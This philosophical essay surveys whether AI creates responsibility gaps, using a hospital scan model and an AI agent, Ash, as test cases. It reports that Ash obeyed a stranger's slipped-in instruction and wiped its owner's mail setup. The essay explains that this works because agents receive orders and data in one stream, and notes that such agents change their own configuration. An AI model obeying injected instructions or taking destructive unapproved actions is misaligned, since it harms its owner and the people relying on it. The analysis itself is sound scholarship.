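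In practice, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an error. Many errors will go unnoticed because the systems make too many decisions for people to check. When someone does notice an error, investigators have to find out whether the fault lay in the model or the data, whether anyone could have predicted it, and which of the many people involved should have done so. Even then, the law may have no means of holding that person accountable. Berber and Srećković think these problems are a reason to reconsider using machine learning for high-stakes decisions at all.

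Most of these obstacles make responsible people hard to find, but don't rule out that they exist. The claim that nobody had control also rests partly on Berber and Srećković's statement that machine-learning models often give different outputs for the same input, which isn't true of every system. Two networks trained on the same scans in a different order may disagree about a patient, but the hospital uses only one, and its weights are fixed. Their objection to the last option relies on the high stakes, which give us a reason to want somebody to be responsible but don't show that anybody is.

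Their argument fits neither test case very well. The developer expected false alarms, and follow-up scans reveal most of them. In the mailbox case, the researchers had a record of who wrote what, so the difficulty is choosing among people whose contributions are already known.

### The lorry driver

Berber and Srećković take "responsible" to mean deserving praise or blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, starts from answerability instead and reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI leaves us with too many responsible people.

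Kiener's argument starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams was interested in the driver's particular kind of regret, while Kiener asks what the driver owes the child's parents. If he told them that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be callous, and his disrespect would harm them further. They are entitled to hear what happened, what precautions he took and that he takes their loss seriously. Even if they already know that he drove carefully, they can expect to hear it from him.

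Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a good reason to take your children to the beach today and fail to do it, that reason becomes a reason to take them tomorrow or, if that's impossible, to make it up to them in some other way. The driver had a duty to guard against accidents. He did everything it required, but the accident happened anyway, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver.

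Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they weren't at fault, when they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, saying that the lorry driver isn't answerable because the accident didn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener's rule differs from strict liability in law, where it makes no difference how careful the defendant was. Under his rule, the driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer for the accident.

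### Carol and Dan

With AI there is usually more than one person in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software Carol designed and which Dan operates. In one version, an undetected problem in Carol's software makes the car accelerate and crash, and Dan's settings do the same at the same moment. Neither of them was careless, and either cause would have been enough. Kiener compares them to two assassins whose bullets hit a victim simultaneously. The presence of another killer excuses neither, so each is fully responsible, though not solely. (If Carol's software had been only a faulty backup that never came into play, Dan alone would have caused the crash, and only he would have to answer for it.)

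In another version, Carol's software speeds up whenever the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

Whether Carol and Dan are now more or less responsible depends on what causing something means. They are less responsible if it means supplying the energy that produces the result, since each supplied less than before, but more responsible if it means making a difference, since this time the crash wouldn't have happened without them. Kiener doesn't need to settle this, because he thinks a person is either answerable or not. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing, and it may be right to approach the bigger contributors first. But everybody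 who contributed, including testers, interface designers, regulators and safety consultants, must answer if asked.

This creates a practical dilemma. We don't have the means to hold so many people answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The second half seems weaker. It would be unjust to single people out for blame, but being asked for an explanation is a much lighter burden, and Kiener himself allows us to begin with those who contributed most. A hospital could also appoint a doctor to answer on its behalf. Kiener suggests that suitable people can volunteer to take responsibility, which would make it fair to turn to them.

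Critics may reply that Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame, not explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat the two separately. Kiener answers that there is a gap only if we need what is missing. He doesn't see why we would need more if people reliably answered for the harms they cause and inquiries could still blame anyone they found to be at fault. His answer is persuasive when everyone took proper care, since blaming a careful person would be unfair.

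The rule itself is easier to attack, because Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a duty to guard against the harms normally associated with it. That is plausible for the hospital and the company that built its model. A contractor who labels scans for an hourly wage surely has a duty to label them carefully, but it is less obvious that she has a duty to protect patients from misdiagnosis. If everyone in the chain is assumed to have that wider duty, it follows easily that everyone is answerable.

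Kiener mentions misdiagnosis by medical AI as a harm that people have a duty to guard against, so the developer and the hospital owe the 990 healthy patients an answer. The answer could be short, as long as it explained why the developer set the threshold so low. When the agent erases the business's messages, the stranger, the owner and the makers of the software would probably all have to answer to the customers, even though the owner is also a victim.

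### Old, inevitable and harmless?

The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) accepts that there are responsibility gaps but thinks they are old, inevitable and harmless. Kasar (2025) holds nearly the reverse, that AI raises a problem about responsibility but not a gap. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the AI gap reduces to one of two familiar problems: how to assign responsibility when many people contributed, or whether a group can be responsible as a whole.

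*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, denies that the involvement of many people creates a responsibility gap. Its example is the 1987 ferry disaster, which Da Silva counts as a gap. A crew member slept while the doors stood open, somebody failed to check them, and the designers had provided no warning lights. It is hard to say how much responsibility each person bears, but several people were responsible. The chapter and Da Silva agree on the facts of the sinking but disagree about whether a "gap" means no responsibility or too little.

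The false alarms support the claim that gaps are old, since doctors have dealt with false positives for as long as they have had screening tests. The mailbox case supports it less well. If a human assistant had erased the messages because a stranger asked, the owner would have known whom to blame first. Replacing the assistant with an agent removes that person, and there may be nobody else who deserves the blame. Such cases also don't always involve many people. If Königs's engineer, who works alone, took every reasonable precaution and her vehicle still injured somebody, there would be no colleagues to divide the responsibility among.

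The claim that some responsibility gaps are inevitable is easier to accept, at least if a gap is just a harm for which nobody is to blame. Nearly everything worth doing carries some risk, and even careful people sometimes cause harm.

Königs has done the most to show that responsibility gaps would be harmless. One worry is that people who can't fairly be blamed will stop being careful. He replies that a gap doesn't protect careless people, so it remains fair to blame them, make them pay for the damage and punish them. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay even if they aren't to blame. But Königs is explicit that he means the penalties people may justly face, and developers presumably respond to the penalties they actually face. If Berber and Srećković are right that investigators can rarely trace an error to its source, a careless developer can pass for a careful one and will have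 little reason to change.

Sparrow also worries that killing people without anyone being responsible shows contempt for them. Königs points out that an army can spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. It can also show respect for the dead in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and he thinks that saving even one life matters more than the message sent by using a weapon. His point about saving lives is strong, but the one about monuments is less convincing if Kiener is right about the lorry driver, because the driver would still need to talk to the parents even if there were a memorial to the child.

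Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had already allowed for this in a note, where he says that if a gap by definition includes an appropriate demand that somebody be responsible, then his claim would simply be that there are no gaps. On this point, he and Champagne seem to disagree mainly about the meaning of “gap”.

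### Gaps in control

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that neither case involves a responsibility gap. They think we should worry instead about machines that aren't safe enough to use. They call this problem a control gap, meaning that the machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep the risk acceptable. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, keeps this concern about control.

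Himmelreich's reply to Sparrow is also about control. He argues that being in command can itself give officers the control that responsibility requires, even if they can't control which target the weapon selects. An officer can control whether people are exposed to the weapon by deciding whether to send it out. The hospital has this kind of control over the false alarms, since it can raise the threshold or stop using the model.

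Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's approach would lead us to ask whether finding 98 cancers justifies 990 false alarms, and whether the hospital could make the false alarms less harmful. These questions are more useful than asking whether the network's autonomy excuses anyone.

The mailbox case is a very clear control gap. Shapira and colleagues explain that an agent's instructions may name its owner but give it no way to check who is speaking. The model also receives orders and ordinary data in the same stream of text, so somebody can slip an order into an email. They add that such agents take drastic actions, such as changing their own configuration, without reliably recognising when they should hand over to a human. The makers can learn from this diagnosis what to repair, but the business owner can't learn from it who should answer for the lost messages. To find out who had a duty to close the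 control gap, we have to return to the other arguments.

### Some gaps may be welcome

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because some choices are tragic, meaning that important values conflict and whatever we do will wrong or harm someone. Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed. The doctor can persuade herself that the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else, who then bears the same burden. A machine would bear no such burden, so delegating the choice to it might spare everybody, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the outcome.

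Setting the threshold for flagging scans resembles a tragic choice, because every setting harms somebody. It is hard to hand this choice to a machine, because software can find the best threshold only after somebody has specified how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, and whoever specifies that number has made the choice. The hospital can still spare its radiologists from making the choice again for each patient. That may be worth doing, but it moves the responsibility to the people who set the number.

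Danaher's argument doesn't excuse the makers of the agent because, as Shapira and colleagues observe, the agent could simply have suggested that Natalie change her password. Organisations may also describe a choice as tragic to avoid responsibility for it. A company that could have hired more staff to handle false alarms wasn't forced to choose between its patients.

### Facts, meanings and fairness

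As of April 2026, philosophers still disagreed about what responsibility gaps are and whether they exist, according to the announcement for *Beyond Responsibility*, a workshop held that month at the German university FAU. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think much of the disagreement goes back to Strawson. One view is that facts about a person's control and knowledge determine whether they are responsible, and that resentment is at best a good guide to those facts. The other is that our practice of holding people responsible makes them responsible.

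In the recent papers that Oimann and Tollon examined, everyone who believed in a gap took the first view. This makes sense, because if responsibility requires a certain amount of control, people may turn out to have too little. If it depends on practice, as the second view holds, a society could remove the gap by starting to hold developers responsible. But most of Strawson's followers also require blame to be appropriate, so they too have to explain when it is appropriate to blame a developer.

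Some of the disagreements above would survive full agreement about the facts, and others would not.

| Question | What it turns on | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer compare thresholds and consider the harm of false alarms? | Facts | Test reports and records of decisions |
| Could the owner have known that the agent would obey a stranger? | Facts | The owner's own tests and what others had published by then |
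| Can investigators tell careless developers from careful ones? | Facts | Trial audits of models with known faults |
| Is the blameless lorry driver "responsible"? | Meaning | Saying "answerable" or "blameworthy" instead |
| Is a gap that troubles nobody still a gap? | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Can we fairly blame people for an error that they could predict only as a rate? | Fairness | Comparison with similar cases |

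The last question matters most for models like the hospital's, and we can't answer it with evidence or a definition. An officer who shells a town for no good reason, knowing that one shell in a hundred will hit a house, can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which house. A company that sells a vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills one in a million doesn't know whom it will kill either, but most of us wouldn't blame it if it had been careful and honest about the risk. Both could predict the harm only as a rate. The cases differ in whether the risk was worth taking, whether the officer or company did enough to reduce it, and whether the people exposed to it stood to benefit and had any say.

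## Can an AI system itself be responsible?

When the agent Ash wiped a mail setup at a stranger's request, Shapira and colleagues included the agent itself among their candidates for blame. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, warns against holding a machine responsible merely to fill a gap in responsibility left by the people around it. A hurricane doesn't become responsible for the damage it does just because nobody else is. We first have to show that the machine is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

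According to List, a responsible agent meets the knowledge and control conditions, and can judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement. Other philosophers add that it must be an appropriate target of blame, and some say it must also be able to feel.

The hospital's network meets few of these conditions. It turns a scan into a score and can't consider whether its threshold is fair. List allows that weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools, and the network seems to be one. AI agents are more serious candidates for responsibility.

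### Acting on goals

List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of what it represents. Ash fits this description because it had a record of the email, had taken on the task of getting rid of it, and used its tools for that purpose. This isn't enough for responsibility, since animals also pursue goals and we don't hold them responsible.

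In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed counting such systems as moral agents anyway. Under their proposal, a system qualifies if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state by itself, adapts, and can do good or harm. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* describes this as "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent may lack free will, mental states and responsibility. Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for a good or evil action if the agent is its source, and responsible only if the agent also had the right intentions. They also propose forms of censure for software that misbehaves, as *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) recounts.

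Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a much weaker sense than the usual one in this debate, which is being open to blame. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, treats it as part of the concept of moral agency that anything subject to moral standards is morally responsible for meeting them. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, would keep the term "moral agent" for human beings. Much of this dispute is about terminology. Both sides can agree that Ash caused harm and that somebody should modify it. Floridi and Sanders don't say that Ash deserves blame, so their proposal doesn't close any responsibility gap.

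### Whose intentions?

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers meet four of the five traditional conditions of moral agency but not the other, because they have no intention to act that arises from their own freedom. Johnson still distinguishes them from natural phenomena such as landslides, because people make computer systems for a purpose, and their intentions remain built into the systems even when those people are absent.

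This describes the hospital's network well. The developer chose to catch nearly every cancer and accept many false flags, and the network applies that choice to patients the developer will never meet. It describes Ash less well, because nobody intended what Ash did. Chris didn't, and Natalie had asked only for one email to be deleted.

The newest argument that language models can't be responsible is also about intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and recognise its actions as its own. Someone who promises to help you move house understands what she has committed herself to, and can see afterwards whether she kept her word. She can do this only if her thoughts mean something to her. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who look at it, so a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature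 is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. They calculate how probable each possible next word is and usually pick one partly at random, and Keshet argues that randomness isn't the same as choosing. In Keshet's view, models that write out long chains of reasoning first are only repeating this process.

The point about randomness is right but doesn't settle much, because the question remains when an operator switches the randomness off. Keshet also says that models don't sample from their own outputs in training. That is no longer true of leading models, because in reinforcement learning a model produces answers that are then scored.

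Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, defends the opposite view. As a functionalist, she thinks a state is a belief or desire because of the role it plays, whether in a brain or a computer. She thinks critics confuse what a model's training rewards with what the model has to do to succeed. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, training on prediction may produce one. She cites Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found a kind of shared workspace inside Claude, Anthropic's language model. Routine processing happens elsewhere, but problems that take several steps pass through the workspace, and its contents affect what Claude later writes.

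This is good evidence that something like deliberation can occur before a model answers. It also weakens the argument that a model has no reasons because it predicts words, since a cell-by-cell description of a radiologist's brain wouldn't mention her reasons either. But it doesn't show that anything in the workspace matters to the model, which is what Keshet requires.

### Responding to moral reasons

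A lift is safe because of how engineers built its parts. A language model, as Sekatskaya points out, reads its safety instructions as text and has to interpret them, and it can also discuss them. Today's models can explain what is wrong with a request and may refuse it, though as recently as 2021 Véliz could write in *Moral zombies* that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that an algorithm can't assess the purpose it serves.

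Producing good moral arguments is easier than acting on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates moral competence, the ability to pick out what matters morally and judge accordingly, from moral agency, which requires acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. A model's good answers to moral questions don't establish that it has the understanding or concern that a person giving those answers would normally have.

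Sekatskaya claims only that current reasoning models are weakly responsive to reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, a process is weakly responsive if, in at least one situation, it would react to a sufficient reason to do something else. Guidance control requires a whole pattern of such responses. Sekatskaya expects this pattern in future models that persist over time and have a stable character. So even her defence of machine agency doesn't establish that today's models are responsible.

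Experiments at Anthropic help to show whether such a pattern exists. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. A model trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost never misbehaved on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself, although giving advice is a different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why. Training a model on cases much like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits.

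Trained values can carry over to new situations, but they often don't. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which aims to make models act as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to give Claude a certain character frequently affect only a narrow range of situations. If a man were always honest in conversation but lied in most of his emails, we would doubt that he understood what is wrong with lying. We may have the same doubt about a model whose good conduct depends on how a situation resembles its training.

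### Can an optimiser have principles?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that language models can't respond to norms, however well they behave. The argument starts from a common training method. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings and gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the first model towards high scores. Because the score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

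Sarma thinks a real agent must meet two conditions that this method rules out. It must treat some limits as ones that no benefit can justify crossing, which Sarma calls incommensurability. It must also stop when it is about to cross such a limit, without first working out whether stopping is worthwhile, which Sarma calls apophatic responsiveness. If an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm, the autopilot keeps calculating from bad data, whereas a human pilot is alarmed and takes over. Ash behaved like the autopilot. It called the reset "nuclear", asked the wrong person to confirm, and went ahead.

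Sarma's argument is weak where it moves from training to the finished model. Training maximises a score, but a model with fixed weights doesn't look up the score of each possible answer and choose the highest. It carries out the calculations that training left behind, and we can't tell from how it was trained whether those calculations include a firm limit. Similarly, a child taught honesty through praise and scolding may grow up to regard lying as out of the question. Sarma replies that optimisation determines everything in a language model but not in a human mind, which assumes what Sarma needs to prove about the trained model.

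Developers can also build a safeguard outside the model, such as a program that blocks any deletion the owner hasn't approved. Such a program would have saved the mailbox, but Sarma would call it a rule, not a norm, because it covers only the cases someone thought of. That seems correct, and it means the credit for the safeguard belongs to the developers.

### Control over its own conduct

Ash could have asked Chris before wiping anything, so in one sense it had the information and control needed for responsibility. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, doubts that this is enough. A machine may choose its actions, but its designers have fixed the beliefs and desires behind the choice, so it is in much the same position as a manipulated person.

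List, like Sparrow, compares a machine's makers to parents, who shape their children's values without controlling what the children later do. But an adult can reject what her parents taught her, and they can't directly change her values back. A developer can retrain a model at any time, and a user can change how an agent acts by editing the text that describes its role.

However, Courtenage's account overstates how much control designers have. If Lindsey is right, developers who try to shape a model's character often fail to get the result they wanted. Matthias based his argument for a responsibility gap on this kind of failure. If designers fixed all of a model's aims, they would be able to say how it will behave. They seem to influence its aims a great deal without fully determining them. But the control they lack doesn't pass to the machine, just as a hypnotist's subject doesn't become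 free when he loses track of what she is doing.

### Does responsibility require feeling?

Philosophers sometimes imagine zombies that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent. Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts. It moves, but it has never felt pain, so it is doubtful that your pain was its reason for moving. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping may likewise be following an instruction without knowing what tired arms feel like.

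Véliz agrees with Hume that beliefs alone never move us to act morally. Without feelings, "values" would be items on a list with numbers attached, and a program has to rely on substitutes for what matters. For example, a robot that must avoid making people cry, as a substitute for not hurting them, would refuse to vaccinate children. Véliz also points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can discuss morality but feel no guilt or sympathy.

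The vaccination example has little force against current language models, which can explain why children cry at injections. The case of psychopaths also gives Véliz's argument less support than it seems to, because many people do blame psychopaths for their crimes. Véliz's central claim is harder to answer. Véliz thinks someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour only because they have felt other kinds of pain. An agent that had never felt anything would have no such experience to draw on.

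Other philosophers disagree. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several who try to explain agency or personhood without consciousness, including Semler, who argued in 2024 that the core capacities for moral agency don't depend on it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) holds that an AI can reason morally in a functional sense, by forming rules, checking them for consistency and applying them to new cases, but leaves open whether responsibility requires more. We also don't know whether any AI system is conscious, so anyone who thinks responsibility requires feeling can't show that Ash is responsible and has no agreed test to prove that it isn't.

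Véliz also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who built and deployed them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be slow to blame a machine, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine is a moral agent. The argument also assumes that blaming one party lets another off, whereas a machine and its maker could in principle both be fully to blame, like the two surgeons who hide a fatal error.

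### Companies have no feelings either

We hold companies responsible although a company, as distinct from its staff, presumably feels nothing. List thinks this means machines could be responsible too. On this view, companies are already a kind of artificial intelligence, made up of people instead of computer hardware. A well-run company has an ethics committee and a compliance department, so outsiders can challenge its conduct and get reasons in reply.

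A company can give reasons only because its members can, and a machine has no such members. List replies that what matters is whether the whole can respond to reasons, not how it does so. By that measure, a language model may do better than many complaints departments. But a complaint to a company can lead to a change of policy that binds everyone there the next year. The agent Ash can apologise, but the apology changes its later behaviour only if somebody stores it where Ash will read it or retrains the model.

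List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take it on in full. List doesn't claim that any existing AI system meets the first condition. Where neither is realistic, owners or operators should be strictly liable for any harm. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that demanding "moral" AI asks too much of engineers when there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva also thinks that transferring liability works only by applying existing rules for groups. Da Silva's view seems right for the hospital, because its patients need an accurate network and somebody who will pay if it fails, and an ability to discuss ethics wouldn't help with either.

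### Punishing a machine

Véliz says locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only someone who values it. But people punish for several reasons, and some of these reasons apply to machines better than others do.

| Purpose | What it takes | Would it work on an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | An offender who deserves to suffer and can | Not if the agent feels nothing |
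| Deterrence | An offender who knows of the penalty and wants to avoid it | Perhaps, if training has made the model avoid such penalties, but then the developer could train it to avoid the harm |
| Reform | A lasting change in how the offender behaves | Yes, by retraining, though the change may not carry over to new situations |
| Protection | A way to stop the offender | Yes, by shutting the agent down |
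| Condemnation | An audience, and on some views an offender who can feel remorse | Only for the audience, as far as anyone can tell |

The methods that work are repairs of the kind we could make to a dishwasher. It is also unclear what we should punish. Ash consists of a language model, some stored files and a set of tools. If Chris deletes the files, the same model still runs other people's agents. If the company that made the model withdraws it, thousands of agents that did nothing wrong stop working.

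Fines for companies avoid these problems because a company has its own money, which its managers and shareholders don't want to lose. An AI agent usually owns nothing and has no shareholders to press it to do better.

None of this proves that a machine can't be responsible. A murderer who dies before trial was still responsible for the murder. But his victims' families can at least condemn him and believe he deserves it. If it could never be fitting to blame a machine, calling it responsible would only mean that it caused the harm.

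Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame, but argues that we lose less as a result than we might think. We ordinarily set a low bar even for people. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine counts as responsible enough, although the moral reason for the limit doesn't motivate her. Gogoshin suggests that machines, which have no selfish impulses, might follow norms more reliably than we do. We should want blame to lead to better conduct and repair of the damage, but it can get in the way of both.

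Gogoshin borrows one example, the carmaker Toyota, from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota at first fired workers for assembly-line mistakes, so they hid small faults until these became big ones. Later it treated every reported fault as useful information about the process, and quality improved greatly. A hospital could treat its network's misses the same way. But this works best when an organisation wants to find its own faults. A developer that profits from hiding them may need the threat of blame, and Gogoshin's case against blaming the machine is no reason to spare the developer.

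### Legal personality

A legal person does not have to be a moral agent. The law lets companies own property, sign contracts and be sued because this is useful, and it could do the same for software. In 2017, a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would have to make good any damage they caused.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, develop this idea without asking what machines are really like. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve practical problems, and they think the bundle can be split, so that an AI agent could be sued without having a vote. Their model is maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the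 victims, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. Personhood can also protect its holder, as when New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. A court could seize the agent's funds or shut down its software if it had a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, by which people could find it.

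The comparison with ships is only partly apt. A ship is valuable, and there is only one of it. An agent may have no money in its account, and anyone with access to its software can copy it before the court acts. The proposal would achieve nothing in the hospital case, because the patients already know who built the network and who used it.

Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. The European Parliament had earlier suggested the idea, but its 2020 resolution on civil liability stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

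The main worry is that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. A developer could set up each of its agents as a separate legal person with a few hundred euros in the bank, and tell victims to sue the agent. List, who is sympathetic to legal personality, insists that nobody should escape punishment because "the algorithm did it", and suggests requiring assets or insurance. But whoever pays for the insurance is an identifiable person or company, and the law could make them liable instead. The best case for legal personality is therefore an agent with no owner, but a rule that every agent must have a registered owner might prevent most such cases.

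### A correct decision that nobody made

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a person may lose something when a machine decides their case, even if the decision is right and there is someone to sue. When a judge sends a man to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would save someone, the person affected deserves a decision by somebody who appreciates what it will do to that particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which we owe people simply because they are people.

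An official who reads out a model's result doesn't bear this weight, because she hasn't made the judgement her own. Susienka thinks a machine can't bear it either, because it isn't aware of itself and doesn't share our vulnerability. The loss is greatest where someone already had a duty to the person, as doctors have to patients and judges to defendants. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some cases, and wants the public to debate which ones.

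She also objects that a model judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in certain respects. This objection is less persuasive, since doctors do the same. A radiologist who says that a spot is probably harmless is relying on what happened to other patients with similar spots.

Human decisions often fall short of Susienka's ideal, and patients need more than respect. If the network misses two cancers where radiologists alone would have missed ten, the eight patients who gain a diagnosis have little reason to complain that a machine looked at their scans first. But when it comes to treatment, an elderly woman who may not survive an operation can reasonably want a doctor to think about her case, decide whether to recommend surgery and tell her in person. A printed recommendation alone doesn't give her the personal consideration she is owed, even if it is right and the hospital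 is fully insured.

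## Does a model's opacity excuse the people behind it?

The hospital's network is a poor candidate for blame, so a patient whose cancer it missed will turn to the people who built and used it. They may appeal to the knowledge condition, replying that they don't know why it missed her tumour and that nobody could have told them. The network is indeed opaque, in that people cannot fully say why it gave a particular output. But opacity can have different causes, and people can know more about the network than this reply suggests.

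### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may keep its model secret. The people who use or inspect the model may lack the training to understand it. Or the model may be so complex that even its engineers can't follow how it reaches a result.

Learning systems are special only in the kind of complexity that makes them opaque. Nobody can read each of a network's weights and work out what it does. Other kinds of opacity are also found elsewhere. A bank can keep a handwritten credit formula secret, and most people can't read ordinary computer code. Coeckelbergh (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that old software may even baffle the developers who maintain it, because people who left long ago wrote most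 of it. But somebody with enough time could still read each instruction in that software and work out what it does.

Secrecy does not excuse the developer who chose it. It may excuse the hospital a little, but the hospital could have refused to buy a model without seeing the test results. Lack of expertise is a fair excuse for a radiologist with many scans to report, but a poor one for her employer, who could have hired a statistician. In both cases somebody knew or could easily have found out. Complexity is more troubling because it may leave everybody ignorant.

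### Ignorance that is somebody's own fault

John, who started the treadmill while Mary was on it, had a good excuse unless he had thrown away the booklet. If a person didn't know what they were doing when the harm occurred, we look for an earlier choice that left them ignorant. Philosophers call this tracing. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a person as indirectly responsible for an outcome when they are directly responsible for something that led to it, such as their own ignorance. The usual example is a drunk driver who couldn't have braked in time but could have left the car at home.

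Responsibility for a harm can be traced to a person's earlier choice only if they controlled that choice and could have foreseen that it risked this kind of harm. The choice must also have made a difference to the outcome.

Suppose the developer trains the network on sharp images from new scanners and releases it without testing it on the older machines that the hospital still uses. The network then misses a tumour in a grainier image from one of those machines. The engineers are to blame for not knowing that this could happen, because they had known about the old scanners for months and a simple test would have revealed the problem. If the hospital had told them that all its scanners were new, it would be to blame instead.

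Choosing an opaque model can also be the earlier fault. A developer could build a scorecard that adds up points for the width of a spot, the roughness of its edges, and the patient's age and smoking history. Anyone can check such a sum. If the scorecard found 98 of the 100 cancers with no more false flags than the network, the developer would have given up a readable model for nothing. If it found only 80, the network would spare 18 patients a missed diagnosis, and it would be hard to condemn the ignorance that came with it. (These figures are invented, and real cases will often fall in between.)

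Even a bad choice of model doesn't always make the developer responsible for the missed tumour. If the scorecard would have missed it too, choosing the network didn't change this patient's diagnosis, although it did leave her without an explanation.

### The recruiter and the hidden bias

Baum and colleagues discuss a personnel manager, Herbert, and a Black woman, April, who applies for a management post. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, he is plainly to blame. If he instead follows a model that ranked her last for those reasons, and nothing on his screen shows this, he knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues think a person can be responsible for an act under one description and not under another, so Herbert may be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. Similarly, somebody who turns on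 a light and electrocutes a neighbour through an unforeseeable fault is responsible only for turning on the light.

Herbert's excuse is weaker if he has watched the model reject one well-qualified Black woman after another and asked no questions, because his ignorance would then be partly his own doing.

The developers may also have an excuse. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* gives a version of the story in which the developers tested for bias and found none, and a trusted independent organisation certified the system. The bias shows up only where race and gender combine. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

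| Shortlisted | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 2 of 50 (4%) | 38 of 150 (25%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White applicants | 78 of 350 (22%) | 82 of 450 (18%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

A tester who compares women with men, and then Black applicants with white ones, finds that the model shortlists 20% of each group. But it shortlists only 4% of Black women. The model's complexity isn't why the tester misses this bias, since anyone who tabulates the rates by race and sex together can see it. A developer who knows that biases can combine like this has little excuse for not making that table.

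Baum and colleagues reply that developers often can't run such checks, because data about sexual orientation, for example, may not exist. The groups also shrink with every characteristic the tester adds, until a low rate among six people could easily be chance. Some biases will therefore escape careful testers. Baum and colleagues add that even the least biased system possible may leave a few applicants at a disadvantage. In such cases Herbert and the developer may both be blameless because they took care, like the makers of a blood test, but the model's opacity does little to excuse them.

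### What the developer doesn't know

"We didn't know" can mean several things, and a developer who pleads ignorance should say which.

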